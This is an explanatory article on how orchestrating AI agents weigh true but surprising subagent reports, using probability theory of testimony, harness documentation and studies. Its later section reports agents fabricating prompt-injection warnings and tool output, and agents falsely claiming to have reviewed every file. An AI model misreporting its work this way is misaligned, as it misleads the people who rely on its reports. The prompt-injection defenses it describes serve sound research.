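# When orchestrating AI agents discount true but surprising reports from their subagents

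## Orchestrators, subagents and reports about inputs the orchestrator has not seen

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in a loop. *Trustworthy agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, says that an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a human. When a task is too big or too varied for one loop, developers often split the work between two levels of agent. An orchestrator divides the task and assigns each part to a subagent, which does the work and sends back a report. The orchestrator then combines the reports.

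A subagent often reports on a file, web page, image or tool output that the orchestrator has not seen. The orchestrator knows this unseen input only through the report. This usually matters little, because most reports describe roughly what the orchestrator expected. But a surprising report describes something the orchestrator thought improbable beforehand. Even when such a report is true, the orchestrator may doubt it, let other subagents outvote it, or leave it out of the answer that a person eventually reads.

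### Why the orchestrator does not read everything itself

A model works from its context window, the text it can use as it writes. The window holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far, and any tool results and files the model has opened. Its size is limited and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's answers can get worse as the window fills.

The worked example in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* is a customer-support agent that looks up an order after a customer writes that it isn't working. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping details to the agent's context window, which draws attention away from the technical fault. In the two-agent version, a lookup agent reads the history in its own context window and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens the support agent needs. However, Anthropic estimates that multi-agent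 systems use three to ten times as many tokens in total as a single agent doing equivalent work.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session in which the separation broke down. While four subagents were working, the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The status check copied one subagent's whole transcript into the orchestrator's window, adding tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output, and a second check did the same. Garg paid for those tokens once, but the text stayed in the window through every later turn. This is one developer's experience, and Garg had no per-call accounting to show how large the cost was compared with others in the session. Garg later wrote standing rules, one of which forbids fetching a full transcript to answer a lightweight question. The rule protects the orchestrator's attention, but it probably also makes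 the orchestrator less likely to check the work behind a report.

Cutting 2,000 tokens to 100 deliberately drops at least 95 per cent of the text, but somebody has to decide what counts as essential before anyone has read the material. Anthropic recommends separate contexts for subtasks that come with clear criteria for what to extract, but nobody will have written a criterion for a surprise. In Anthropic's sample program, the support agent gets only the order's status and purchase date. If the history also showed that the customer had already returned two units with the same fault, the program would have no field for that information.

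### One report, from the file to the answer

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. When a programmer submits a change to a program, the orchestrator has one subagent look for security holes, another check test coverage, another check coding style, and another check that the change fits the program's architecture. Suppose the security subagent finds that the new code lets anyone skip the login check.

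The next steps depend on the harness, the software around the models that launches agents, carries their messages and sets their permissions. Anthropic documents one such harness, the coding tool Claude Code, in detail. In Claude Code, the orchestrator first writes a delegation message that summarizes the subtask. An ordinary subagent starts from that message with a fresh context window, so it sees neither the conversation with the programmer nor the files the orchestrator has already read. It also gets its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. By default, it runs on the same model as the orchestrator. A variant called a fork inherits the entire conversation instead of starting fresh.

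The subagent then opens the login code. The code, the failed searches and the reasoning all stay in the subagent's context window. It writes a final report of perhaps three sentences, one of which describes the flaw. The harness scans the report, adds a header marking it as subagent output, and delivers it to the orchestrator. Subagents normally run in the background, so the report usually arrives in a later turn, inside an automated notice that the work is complete.

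The orchestrator has a three-sentence report on a file it has never opened, along with reports from the other subagents. It writes a single review, which the programmer reads. Claude Code keeps the subagent's transcript for 30 days by default, so the programmer could in principle trace the flaw back to the line of code, but would have no reason to try if the review left the flaw out.

The chain can be longer in Claude Code, where subagents can launch their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A finding from the bottom layer passes through three more agents before a person sees it, and each decides what to keep. Anthropic compares the loss of fidelity in such handoffs to a "telephone game".

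### Five fates of a true report

If the programmer never hears of the login flaw, communication may have failed at any of several points. The table separates five cases and lists what a full record of the session would contain in each.

| Fate | In the code review | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Never sought | No subagent examines the login code, or the one assigned to it stops too early | The login code appears in no agent's transcript |
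| Never sent | The subagent reads the faulty code and leaves the flaw out of its report | The code is in the subagent's transcript; the flaw is missing from its report |
| Lost by the harness | The subagent reports the flaw, but the text never reaches the orchestrator | The flaw is in the subagent's last message and missing from the orchestrator's context |
| Received but discounted | The orchestrator has the report and gives it less weight than the evidence for it warrants | The report is in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator treats the flaw as doubtful or unreal |
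| Believed but not acted on | The orchestrator accepts that the flaw is real and approves the change anyway | The orchestrator's own text affirms the flaw, and its answer ignores it |

Here, saying that an orchestrator "believed" a claim means only that its later text treats the claim as true. An orchestrator discounts a report when it gives the report less weight than the evidence for it warrants, and dismisses a report when it gives it no weight. Strictly speaking, an orchestrator can discount only a report it has received.

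Developers have also seen information fail to reach the orchestrator in several other ways. Anthropic says the most significant failure of subagents assigned to check work is that they run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. Nobody then learns what the remaining tests would have revealed. A harness can also lose material when an error stops a subagent partway through, though Claude Code passes on the text produced so far and marks it as incomplete.

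An orchestrator can fail to act on a finding it fully believes because it doesn't see what the finding affects. In the code review, the login flaw may undermine the architecture subagent's conclusions, but that subagent cannot know about the flaw unless the orchestrator notices the connection and passes the finding along. Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs, critical details are often "lost or summarized away".

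The programmer cannot tell these cases apart, because the same finding is missing from the review in each. But the remedies are quite different. A better delegation message helps when nobody looked, but not when the orchestrator had the finding in its context and disbelieved it. So a report of a correct warning being lost in a multi-agent system is evidence of discounting only if the record shows that the warning reached the orchestrator, and only if the orchestrator then gave it too little weight. Discounting and failure to act are especially easy to confuse, and telling them apart usually requires reading the orchestrator's intermediate text or asking it a follow-up question.

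Judging that an orchestrator trusted a report "too little" also requires a standard for how much trust the report deserved. Improbable claims need stronger evidence than routine ones, and agents sometimes report things they never observed, so an orchestrator that hesitates over a true report has not necessarily made a mistake.

### How far the report resembles testimony

An orchestrator that receives a report about an input it has not seen is roughly in the position of a juror hearing a witness. Both have to judge a claim by how likely it was to begin with, how reliable its source is, and whether other sources agree. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to weigh testimony, and much of what they worked out applies to orchestrators.

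Unlike a juror, who cannot go back to the night of the crime, an orchestrator can often just open the file. In Claude Code it can usually also resume the subagent, whose history of tool calls, results and reasoning is intact, and ask which line it meant. Checking uses tokens and clutters the context window, but often only a little for a single surprising claim. When a check is that easy, the sensible response to a surprising report is to make the check rather than reject the report without looking.

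The orchestrator can't always check an input itself. In some Claude Code sessions, a built-in subagent reads all the web pages, and the main conversation has no tool for fetching them. The orchestrator can still send another subagent to the same page, but a second report is weaker evidence than seeing the page directly. Some inputs can't be rechecked by any agent, such as a page that has since changed or a tool result that depended on when the tool was run.

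The comparison with human witnesses also weakens because the subagents may be copies of one model. Agreement among three people is strong evidence partly because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three instances of one model may well do so, since they share the same training and blind spots, and their agreement is therefore weaker evidence. This is a reason not to let subagents that have not read a file outvote one that has. If two of them find its claim implausible, they may add nothing to the expectation that the orchestrator already had.

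When the orchestrator and the subagent are the same model, the orchestrator has a reason to take a lone surprising report seriously. If it finds the claim improbable because of what the model learned in training, the subagent started with the same expectation and reported the claim anyway after reading the file. The orchestrator would quite likely have written the same report if it had read the file itself. The report may still be wrong, since a copy can misread the file in the same way the orchestrator would have. This argument doesn't apply when the two are different models, as when a developer sends routine searches to a cheaper one.

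Human witnesses also have reputations, but a new subagent is normally a new instance with no past of its own. The only track record available to the orchestrator is the general record of the model or of that type of subagent.

### What developers tell models about subagent output

Developers' written guidance mostly concerns whether an agent should obey what it reads. This is because they worry about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping a model will follow them. A subagent that has read such a source can pass the instructions to the orchestrator in its report.

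Claude Code handles this with the header and the scan. According to Anthropic, the header labels any instructions or claims of approval in the report as the subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user. The scan looks for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions certain permission settings. It can add a backslash to break the imitation or a warning line at the top, but it never removes or rewords anything. A subagent, by contrast, treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction of its task.

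Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution*, which underlies the product documentation, the final authority on its vision for Claude. Its announcement of that text, *Claude's new constitution*, lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users as the "principals" whom Claude is to help, and a subagent is none of these.

OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition assigns each source of instructions a level of authority. The company's fixed rules rank highest, followed by system messages, developers and users, while tool messages have "No Authority". Instructions inside tool output count as "information rather than instructions to follow". This rule applies to a subagent's report when the harness delivers it as the result of a tool call.

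The rule has exceptions, because a user can delegate authority to a source. A request to write code, for example, implicitly delegates authority to the instruction files that programmers leave in a project for coding agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the October 2025 change as giving relevant tool outputs implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The same edition also requires an agent to keep its subagents within the scope of action that the user agreed to, and to make sure they obey an order to stop.

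OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated chain of command, the scheme that ranks instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". That judgment covers the document as a whole and does not establish that the rule on tool output kept its wording.

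Neither the Claude Code header nor the 2025 rule on tool output settles how far an orchestrator should believe a report, since "information" can be true, false or doubtful. Information is also harder to separate from instruction in warnings than in most reports, because a warning tends to contain both. For example, a subagent might write, "Do not run this migration. The backup is empty." The first sentence is an instruction, which neither company's rule requires the orchestrator to obey. The second is a factual claim, and if it is true, the user's wish to keep the data is reason enough to stop, even if the subagent has no authority.

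An orchestrator that applied the rule crudely might reject the claim along with the command. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this, because Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their models do not always behave as their guidance intends. One example in the 2025 Model Spec suggests a better response. A user asks the assistant to follow a company web page on security, and the page contains an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user what it found, explains why it looks wrong, and asks for confirmation before changing anything.

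## How much a surprising report deserves to be believed

Philosophers and mathematicians largely developed the standard for how far to believe an improbable report in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, while arguing about miracles. Their arithmetic applies to any witness, including a language model reporting on a file it has read.

### Hume's rule and Price's lottery

The best-known argument for doubting improbable reports comes from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume held that people trust witnesses because, in their experience, witnesses are usually right. But a report of a wildly unusual event conflicts with their experience of how the world usually goes, and a sensible listener sides with whichever body of experience is stronger. If someone says that a dead man came back to life, Hume compares the chance that it happened with the chance that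 the speaker is lying or mistaken, and will "always reject the greater miracle". Applied to improbable events in general, the rule is to believe a report only when a false report would be even less probable than the event.

Richard Price, a minister and early actuarial mathematician, answered Hume in a 1767 dissertation, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price had already published an essay on probability that his friend Thomas Bayes left behind. In *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Stigler (2018) credits Price with roughly half of that essay and concludes that he took on the work to refute Hume.

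Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as the birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than a mistake in the paper, so a reader who followed Hume's rule would reject all nine stories, although six are true by assumption. Price also noted that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable before the draw, yet people believe an ordinary report of it without hesitation.

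A short calculation shows why they are right to. Suppose a lottery has N tickets, all equally likely to win, and a newspaper prints the correct number 99% of the time. When it errs, it is equally likely to print any of the N − 1 wrong numbers. The paper reports that ticket 718 won. This can have come about in two ways:

- Ticket 718 won and the paper got it right. The probability is 1/N × 0.99, or 0.99/N.
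- Another ticket won, the paper erred, and the wrong number it printed happened to be 718. The probability is (N − 1)/N × 0.01 × 1/(N − 1), or 0.01/N.

A true report of 718 is 99 times as probable as a false one, so the report is 99% likely to be true. N cancels out, so the answer is the same for a thousand tickets or a billion. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, works through the case of 1,000 tickets. Someone who held ticket 718 and followed Hume's rule would compare a 1% chance of a misprint with a 0.1% chance of winning. They would wrongly disbelieve the newspaper, because the rule leaves out the 998 other wrong numbers that a mistaken newspaper could have printed.

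Many subagent reports resemble the winning number. A subagent might report that a fault is on line 3,412, or that an invoice comes to $48,219.07. The orchestrator would have considered either claim very unlikely beforehand, but a subagent that misread the file could have named thousands of other lines or amounts, so it was also unlikely to give that particular answer by mistake. The orchestrator therefore has no reason to doubt a report merely because it is specific.

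### When false reports cluster on a few contents

Price's result depends on errors being spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. In a chapter that Earman also reprints, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in 1814 that uneven errors can make a report much less credible. In his example, a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that number 79 came out of an urn of 1,000 numbers. With evenly spread errors, the report is 90% likely to be true. If the witness has bet on 79, so that one in nine of their false reports would name it, the probability drops to 7.5%.

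In another of Laplace's examples, the urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the same witness reports a white ball. A witness who misreports a black ball from this urn can only call it white. The probability that the ball is white and the witness reports it correctly is 1/1,000 × 9/10. The probability that it is black and the witness misreports it is 999/1,000 × 1/10, which is 111 times as large. The report is only 0.9% likely to be true, even though the witness is as accurate as before.

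Price missed this. He claimed that if such a witness reported that the one black ball had been drawn from a heap with 99 white ones, the report would still be 90% likely to be true. The right figure is about 8%. Earman shows that Price was wrong about this case, though he was right about the lottery.

So how far to believe a surprising report depends on how often the source would produce that particular report if it were false, which the source's overall accuracy does not settle. Millican corrects Hume's rule to account for this. In his version, testimony makes an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event would be less probable than the event itself. This holds for events rarer than the source's failures to report them. Hume's original rule works well where a source has only one way to be wrong. Millican's example is a yes-or-no genetic test that is right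 99.9% of the time, for a condition that affects one person in a million, so that only one positive result in 1,002 is correct.

Millican credits Hume with seeing that such base rates matter. Earman credits him with much less. He argues that Hume's maxim is true only when read as the tautology that testimony cannot make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more likely than not.

Although Price was wrong about the balls, he understood why false reports cluster. He wrote that people hesitate to believe that number 1 was drawn first in a lottery, but accept number 1,500 at once. The two are equally likely to be drawn, but someone who wants to tell a striking story is more likely to falsely report number 1. Price also imagined people who have bet on a particular number. Someone who knows of the bet will have trouble convincing them that their number came up, but a stranger who has never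 heard of it will not.

Something similar probably happens when an orchestrator delegates. If it sends a subagent to look for live passwords, the instructions describe what to look for, and the subagent may mistake a harmless string for a password. A subagent that mentions a password in passing while listing a project's dependencies is more like the stranger, because little other than the file's contents would have prompted the remark.

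### The odds formula and a password

Bayes' rule, the general formula behind these examples, is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report changes them as follows:

**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

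Suppose one file in 1,000 holds a live password, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A subagent reports a password in 95% of the files that hold a live one. If it also reports a password in 0.1% of clean files, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001, or 950. A report then raises the odds to 950 to 999, so it is 49% likely to be true. If the subagent instead reports a password in 1% of clean files, the likelihood ratio is 95, and the report is 8.7% likely to be true.

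Counting files makes the low figure easier to accept. Of a million files, 1,000 hold passwords, and the subagent reports 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 clean files, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than one in eleven of its warnings is therefore true, even though it gives the right answer for about 99% of all files.

An orchestrator that mostly disbelieves this subagent is therefore not discounting its reports. It would be if it treated an 8.7% chance as zero, or if it doubted a subagent that errs on only 0.1% of clean files just as much.

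The result depends far more on false alarms than on misses. If the subagent with the 1% false-alarm rate caught every real password instead of 95% of them, its reports would be 9.1% likely to be true instead of 8.7%. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise the figure to 49%. Developers who want to know how far to trust a warning should therefore measure how often their subagents raise one on clean material by fabricating or misreading something.

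The prior probability matters just as much, and it depends on which files the orchestrator counts. Passwords may turn up in one file in 1,000 overall but in one configuration file in 20. For a configuration file, the same 1% rate of false alarms gives odds of 95 to 19 that the report is true, or about 83%. The orchestrator may not know what kind of file the subagent opened, so a report that describes the file as well as the password lets it start from a better prior.

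No likelihood ratio can raise a prior probability of zero. Earman's main complaint against Hume is that Hume treats uniform past experience as certainty, which gives exceptions a probability of zero and makes it pointless to look for them. Earman notes that physicists have never seen a proton decay but still pay for experiments that might detect it.

Hume thought that an Indian prince who had never seen frost "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of it, though he allowed that very strong testimony should have convinced him. Price discussed a similar story about a king of Siam and blamed the king's disbelief on ignorance, because experience of a warm climate is little evidence of what water does in a cold one. An orchestrator whose expectations come from ordinary files is in a similar position when a subagent opens an unusual one.

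### What other subagents' reports add

A second report can raise the probability a great deal if the two subagents' errors are independent. Suppose another subagent with the same error rates reads the file and also reports a password. The orchestrator can then multiply the odds by 95 again, which raises the probability from 8.7% to 90%. But if the two subagents always make the same errors, the second report adds no evidence, because it would have matched the first whether or not the file contained a password.

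Even a partial overlap between the subagents' errors removes most of the benefit. In the fourth row of the table, the second subagent repeats one in five of the first one's false alarms.

| Reports received, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Probability of a live password |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 8.7% |
| Two, with independent errors | 90% |
| Two, with one false alarm in five repeated | 31% |
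| Two, with fully shared errors | 8.7% |

In 1838 Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, argued against Hume by appealing to the power of independent witnesses. In Earman's reconstruction of the argument, enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior improbability short of impossibility, even if each is often wrong. Each witness need only be more likely to report the event when it happened than when it did not. Independence is harder to secure, and an orchestrator cannot assume it when its subagents are copies of one model.

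The formula also shows when other subagents' silence should count against a report. The more careful subagent's report is 49% likely to be true. If a second subagent equally good at the task reads the same file and finds no password, and its errors are independent, the probability falls to 4.5%, and the orchestrator is right to doubt the warning. But a subagent that never opened the file would have been silent whether or not the file held a password. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 49% however many such subagents there are.

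### When rereading beats deciding

An orchestrator with access to the file can reread it instead of simply believing or disbelieving the report. Suppose that rereading uses 1 unit of time and money and shows for certain whether the file contains a password, and that missing a password loses 1,000 units. If the probability of a password is p, ignoring the report loses 1,000 × p units on average, so rereading is better whenever p exceeds 0.1%.

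Even the weak report, with an 8.7% chance of being true, is far above that threshold. Ignoring it means an expected loss of 87, compared with 1 for rereading the file. The orchestrator would reread 10,940 files per million, or 11 to 12 for each real password found, and finding each password would avoid a loss of 1,000.

Rereading the file can also be better than acting on the report without checking it. Suppose that acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 50 units, perhaps because changing the password locks engineers out for an afternoon. Acting without a check then has an average loss of 50 × (1 − p), which is more than the 1 unit lost by rereading unless p exceeds 98%. Under these assumptions, the orchestrator should reread the file at any probability between 0.1% and 98%. It hardly matters whether it puts the probability at 9% or 49%, because dismissing the report would be a mistake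 in either case.

The range of probabilities at which checking is worthwhile shrinks as the loss from checking rises or checks become less conclusive. If a reread carries a loss of 20, it is worthwhile only when the report is between 2% and 60% likely to be true. If the loss is 100, a reread is never worthwhile, because a false alarm loses only 50. The orchestrator should then act without checking on any report that is more than about 4.8% likely to be true. That includes the report at 8.7%, where the average loss is about 46 from acting and 87 from ignoring it.

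### Whether an implausible message should lower trust in its source

A surprising report is evidence about its source as well as about what it describes. A witness who says something very unlikely may have seen something rare, or may tend to say such things whether or not they are true. Philosophers have proposed formal models of how a listener should weigh these possibilities.

In a model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a source is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomizer, and makes the report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The listener updates the probability of the claim and the probability that the source is reliable at the same time. Take a claim with a prior probability of 10%, sources that each have an even chance of being reliable, and randomizers that make the report half the time. As independent sources report the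 claim one after another, the two probabilities move like this:

| Sources reporting the claim | Probability of the claim | Probability that any one of them is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

The first report lowers trust in its source from 50% to 17%, but it also makes the claim more than twice as likely as before. An orchestrator can therefore be right to trust a subagent less after a surprising report, even though it should also consider the claim more likely than it did before.

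Trust then recovers as other sources agree. Madsen and colleagues call this path U-shaped. They compared the model with how people revise their trust in independent sources and in sources that are partly dependent because they share a background.

In this model, an implausible report lowers trust in its source only if the claim was less likely to be true than a randomizer was to report it. In a lottery with errors spread evenly across the numbers, the two probabilities are equal, so a report of the winning number doesn't change trust in the newspaper.

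One objection to lowering trust in the subagent is that it can lead to double counting. The table already includes the effect of the claim's improbability on trust in the source. An orchestrator that lowered its trust to 17% and then weighed the same report again at that figure would count that effect twice. Earman finds a similar mistake in the second half of Hume's maxim, which has the listener weigh both sides and then subtract the force of the losing argument.

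Another objection is that the listener's expectations may be wrong. If the 10% prior was a mistake, the listener now trusts a source less for a correct report and will give less weight to its next one. Over many reports, the listener could lose trust in the sources that could have corrected it. Checking the claim prevents this. In the example, a source whose first report proves true is 67% likely to be reliable, more than at the start, and one whose report proves false cannot be reliable. This is a reason to base trust on past accuracy where the orchestrator can observe it.

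An implausible report can deserve more confidence than a plausible one when several independent witnesses agree on it. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) analyse this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*. Suppose two witnesses each name a culprit, each has an even chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses pick a name at random. If there are ten equally likely suspects and both witnesses name the same one, they are 93% likely to be right. With 100 suspects, the figure is 99%, because although each suspect is less likely to be guilty, two random picks are also much less likely to agree.

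Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Erik Olsson had criticized the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's account of corroborating testimony. In 2002, Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder defended Cohen using an improved version of Olsson's probabilistic model. Olsson replied that he welcomed some of the improvements but thought the defence failed. The suspects example works because unreliable witnesses tend to guess differently. If two copies of one model tend to make the same odd mistake, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

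### Trust without a record

All these calculations need an error rate, which an orchestrator may not have for a new kind of subagent or an unfamiliar kind of file. What it should do then depends partly on why testimony deserves trust, which people have long disputed.

Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, and that these reasons come from ordinary experience of when speakers are right. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, counts Hume as a reductionist because Hume judges testimony like any other evidence. Anti-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker by default unless there is reason for doubt. Price leaned towards this view. He traced trust in testimony chiefly to a regard for truth that people find in themselves and can expect in others, and called testimony "SENSE at second-hand".

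Price's grounds do not easily apply to language models. An orchestrator cannot assume that a subagent shares a human regard for truth, although developers train models to be honest. The reductionist approach of measuring how often subagents are right seems safer where that is possible.

But Price also observed that most of what anyone calls experience is itself the testimony of others. This is even more true of language models, whose expectations come largely from text that people wrote. When an orchestrator weighs its own sense of what is likely against a subagent's report, it is mostly weighing older, more general testimony against a new report about a particular file. The older testimony covers far more cases, but the people who wrote it had not read that file.

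### A Bayesian controller above the models

A language model acting as an orchestrator may not follow this arithmetic. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how different kinds of evidence affected GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's confidence in their answers. Sound evidence raised their confidence, but irrelevant passages, which should have made no difference, tended to lower it. On a set of science questions, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 85% to 71%. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

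Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the models as they are and putting the arithmetic in a separate controller that decides which agent to call next and when to stop. The controller keeps a probability for each possible answer to a question that matters for the task. In one of their examples the question is what caused an outage, and the possible answers are a memory leak, a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of operations) and a change in an outside service. One agent inspects the logs, another reviews recent code changes, and the controller treats each message as noisy evidence. It updates its beliefs by this rule:

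**new belief in an answer ∝ old belief × (probability of the message if that answer is true)^α**

The symbol ∝ means the controller rescales the results to add up to one. The exponent α is a reliability weight for the agent that sent the message. At α = 1 the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at lower values the message counts for less. The controller would learn both the message probabilities and the weights from past tasks with known outcomes, such as whether code passed its tests. It would call another agent only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeded the cost of the call, which is why it would reread the password file. If it were still too uncertain, it could pass the question to a human.

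Papamarkou and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a controller with explicit beliefs. One is to make language models themselves Bayesian, but they consider this out of reach in realistic systems, and a controller would still have to weigh costs. Another is to rely on prompts and fixed workflows, as most developers do now. They accept that this works well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is limited evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities hurts it, but they expect the case for a controller to grow with longer tasks and higher stakes. Reinforcement learning and related methods can also handle uncertainty without explicit beliefs. They reply that explicit beliefs make it easier to decide when to gather more information, abstain or ask a human.

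They also admit that correlated evidence can make the controller overconfident. The update rule treats messages as independent given the true answer, but agents that share a model, a prompt or retrieved documents are likely to share errors as well, so the controller would count one mistake several times. Their remedies include lowering the exponents, modelling the dependence directly, recalibrating against real outcomes, and abstaining or asking a human when the controller's confidence is fragile.

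Lowering the exponents can make the controller give reports too little weight, as the password example shows. Suppose a designer expects two subagents with the 1% false-alarm rate to share all their errors, and sets α to one half for each. Two reports together then give a probability of 8.7%, which is correct if the errors are fully shared. But if the errors are independent, the probability should be 90%. And when only one subagent has read the file, its report gives about 1% instead of 8.7%. Guarding against false agreement in this way therefore also discounts a surprising report from a single subagent. This does less harm if the controller also considers the effort of checking, since 1% is still ten times the probability at which rereading the file becomes worthwhile.

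Such a controller also has difficulty with surprises because someone has to list the possible answers in advance. Suppose an intruder caused the outage and the agent reading the logs reports this. If the controller's list contains only a memory leak, a race condition and an outside change, it gives an intruder zero probability and has to treat the report as evidence for one of those three. A designer could add "something else" to the list, but the controller would then need an estimate of how likely each message is when the cause is something else, and past logs may contain few examples to learn from. Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points, not complete systems, and list handling correlated evidence and unfamiliar conditions among the open research problems.

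## A fabricated warning and the rate of false reports

An orchestrator has good reason to doubt some surprising reports, because agents sometimes describe things that never happened. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, Jeff Huber (2026) details one case from building an app with two coding agents. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the changes, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed them. At 2:37 a.m. on May 30, 2026, Claude drafted a description of a change and added a security note. It wrote that, while reading a file, it had encountered a prompt injection, hidden text meant to make it create an unrelated shortcut in Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. Claude added that it had checked the real file, found it clean and executed nothing.

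There had been no injection. Two minutes later Claude searched for such text, found none, and wrote "I invented that note". The note never reached the public description. But at 2:51, just after Huber asked Claude whether it was OK, Claude reported the injection to him again. This time it said the hostile text was in a different file, a log of Codex's reviews, and quoted the exact command, which would have set up a way to save changes without running the project's checks. It asked him how to proceed. Huber chose to investigate the injection first, and only then asked whether it was real. Claude searched the review logs, found nothing, and said it had hallucinated the attack. About ten minutes later it caught itself inventing a command's output in a handover document that Huber had told it to keep free of hallucinations.

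This is one user's account. Claude wrote part of the narrative and extracted the quotations from its own transcript, and the evidence that no injection existed comes from Claude's searches. The false report also went to a person, so the case can't show how an orchestrator would have handled it. But an orchestrator would have seen a named file, an exact command and a statement that the agent had already checked, details that usually make a warning more credible.

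Huber suspects that his instructions, which were full of warnings about prompt injection, made Claude more likely to blame an injection when it got confused. Some tools had returned faulty or empty output that night, and the session was very long. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects other users' reports of the same model inventing output after the harness cancelled some of several simultaneous tool calls. Bug reports can't show how common the problem is, and yurukusa sells a handbook on it.

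madewithlove's *my email agent invented a prompt injection then fell for it* describes another Claude agent that invented an injection, this time while sorting its owner's email. The command to read one message failed at first. When it worked, Claude Code saved the long result to disk and showed the model a short preview that cut off the email's text. Email text arrives encoded, so the agent next tried to decode it. Because it had no encoded text, it wrote some itself and ran that through a real decoder, which returned a prompt injection. The actual email confirmed a registration for an online conference. The owner also blames the warnings in the agent's instructions, but cannot prove it because the log did not include the model's reasoning.

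### How often agents report things that did not happen

Several studies from 2026 measured false reports, but they counted different things. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for values that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance, and made every tool call return an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false excuse for not having one. The rate was 45.3% when the tool signalled success but had blanked out the value, and zero when it returned an explicit error. The count includes answers that repeated blanked-out or garbled text as if it were the value, which a reader would probably notice.

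Every call in this test failed, so 14.1% is not the share of ordinary reports that are false. If one call in 100 failed in the same ways, about one in 700 reports based on a single call would be false. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. It fell to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin by stating whether retrieval had succeeded.

Partial data seems especially hazardous. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the DeepSeek model that fabricated least overall still did so in 27.2% of the runs in which a tool returned only part of the data. The agents rarely questioned a plausible fragment, and repeated the faulty call in only 55 of 609 such runs.

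The harness sometimes contributes to fabrication. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) covers 13 models, many of them now old. Among runs with substantive failures, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. In most cases where a proprietary model had received no tool output, it had written the tool request and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result.

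Newer models appear to make things up less often. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.8% on prompts with missing material, where the best earlier model had scored 80.8%. On prompts that called for tools it lacked, it scored 84.8%, up from 61.8%. These scores seem to be the share of answers without inventions, which would mean the model still invented something in about 6% of the first set and 15% of the second. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

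False claims about completed work are much more common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, by giving them sets of files and comparing their final reports with the record of what they had read. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the unread files. The researchers counted a file as read even if the agent had seen only one line of it. But they designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, so the rates may well be lower in everyday work.

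Agents reported a defect planted in the files 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The 1.8% suggests that agents seldom identify a specific defect by guessing, but it is not a false-alarm rate, because the defects were real.

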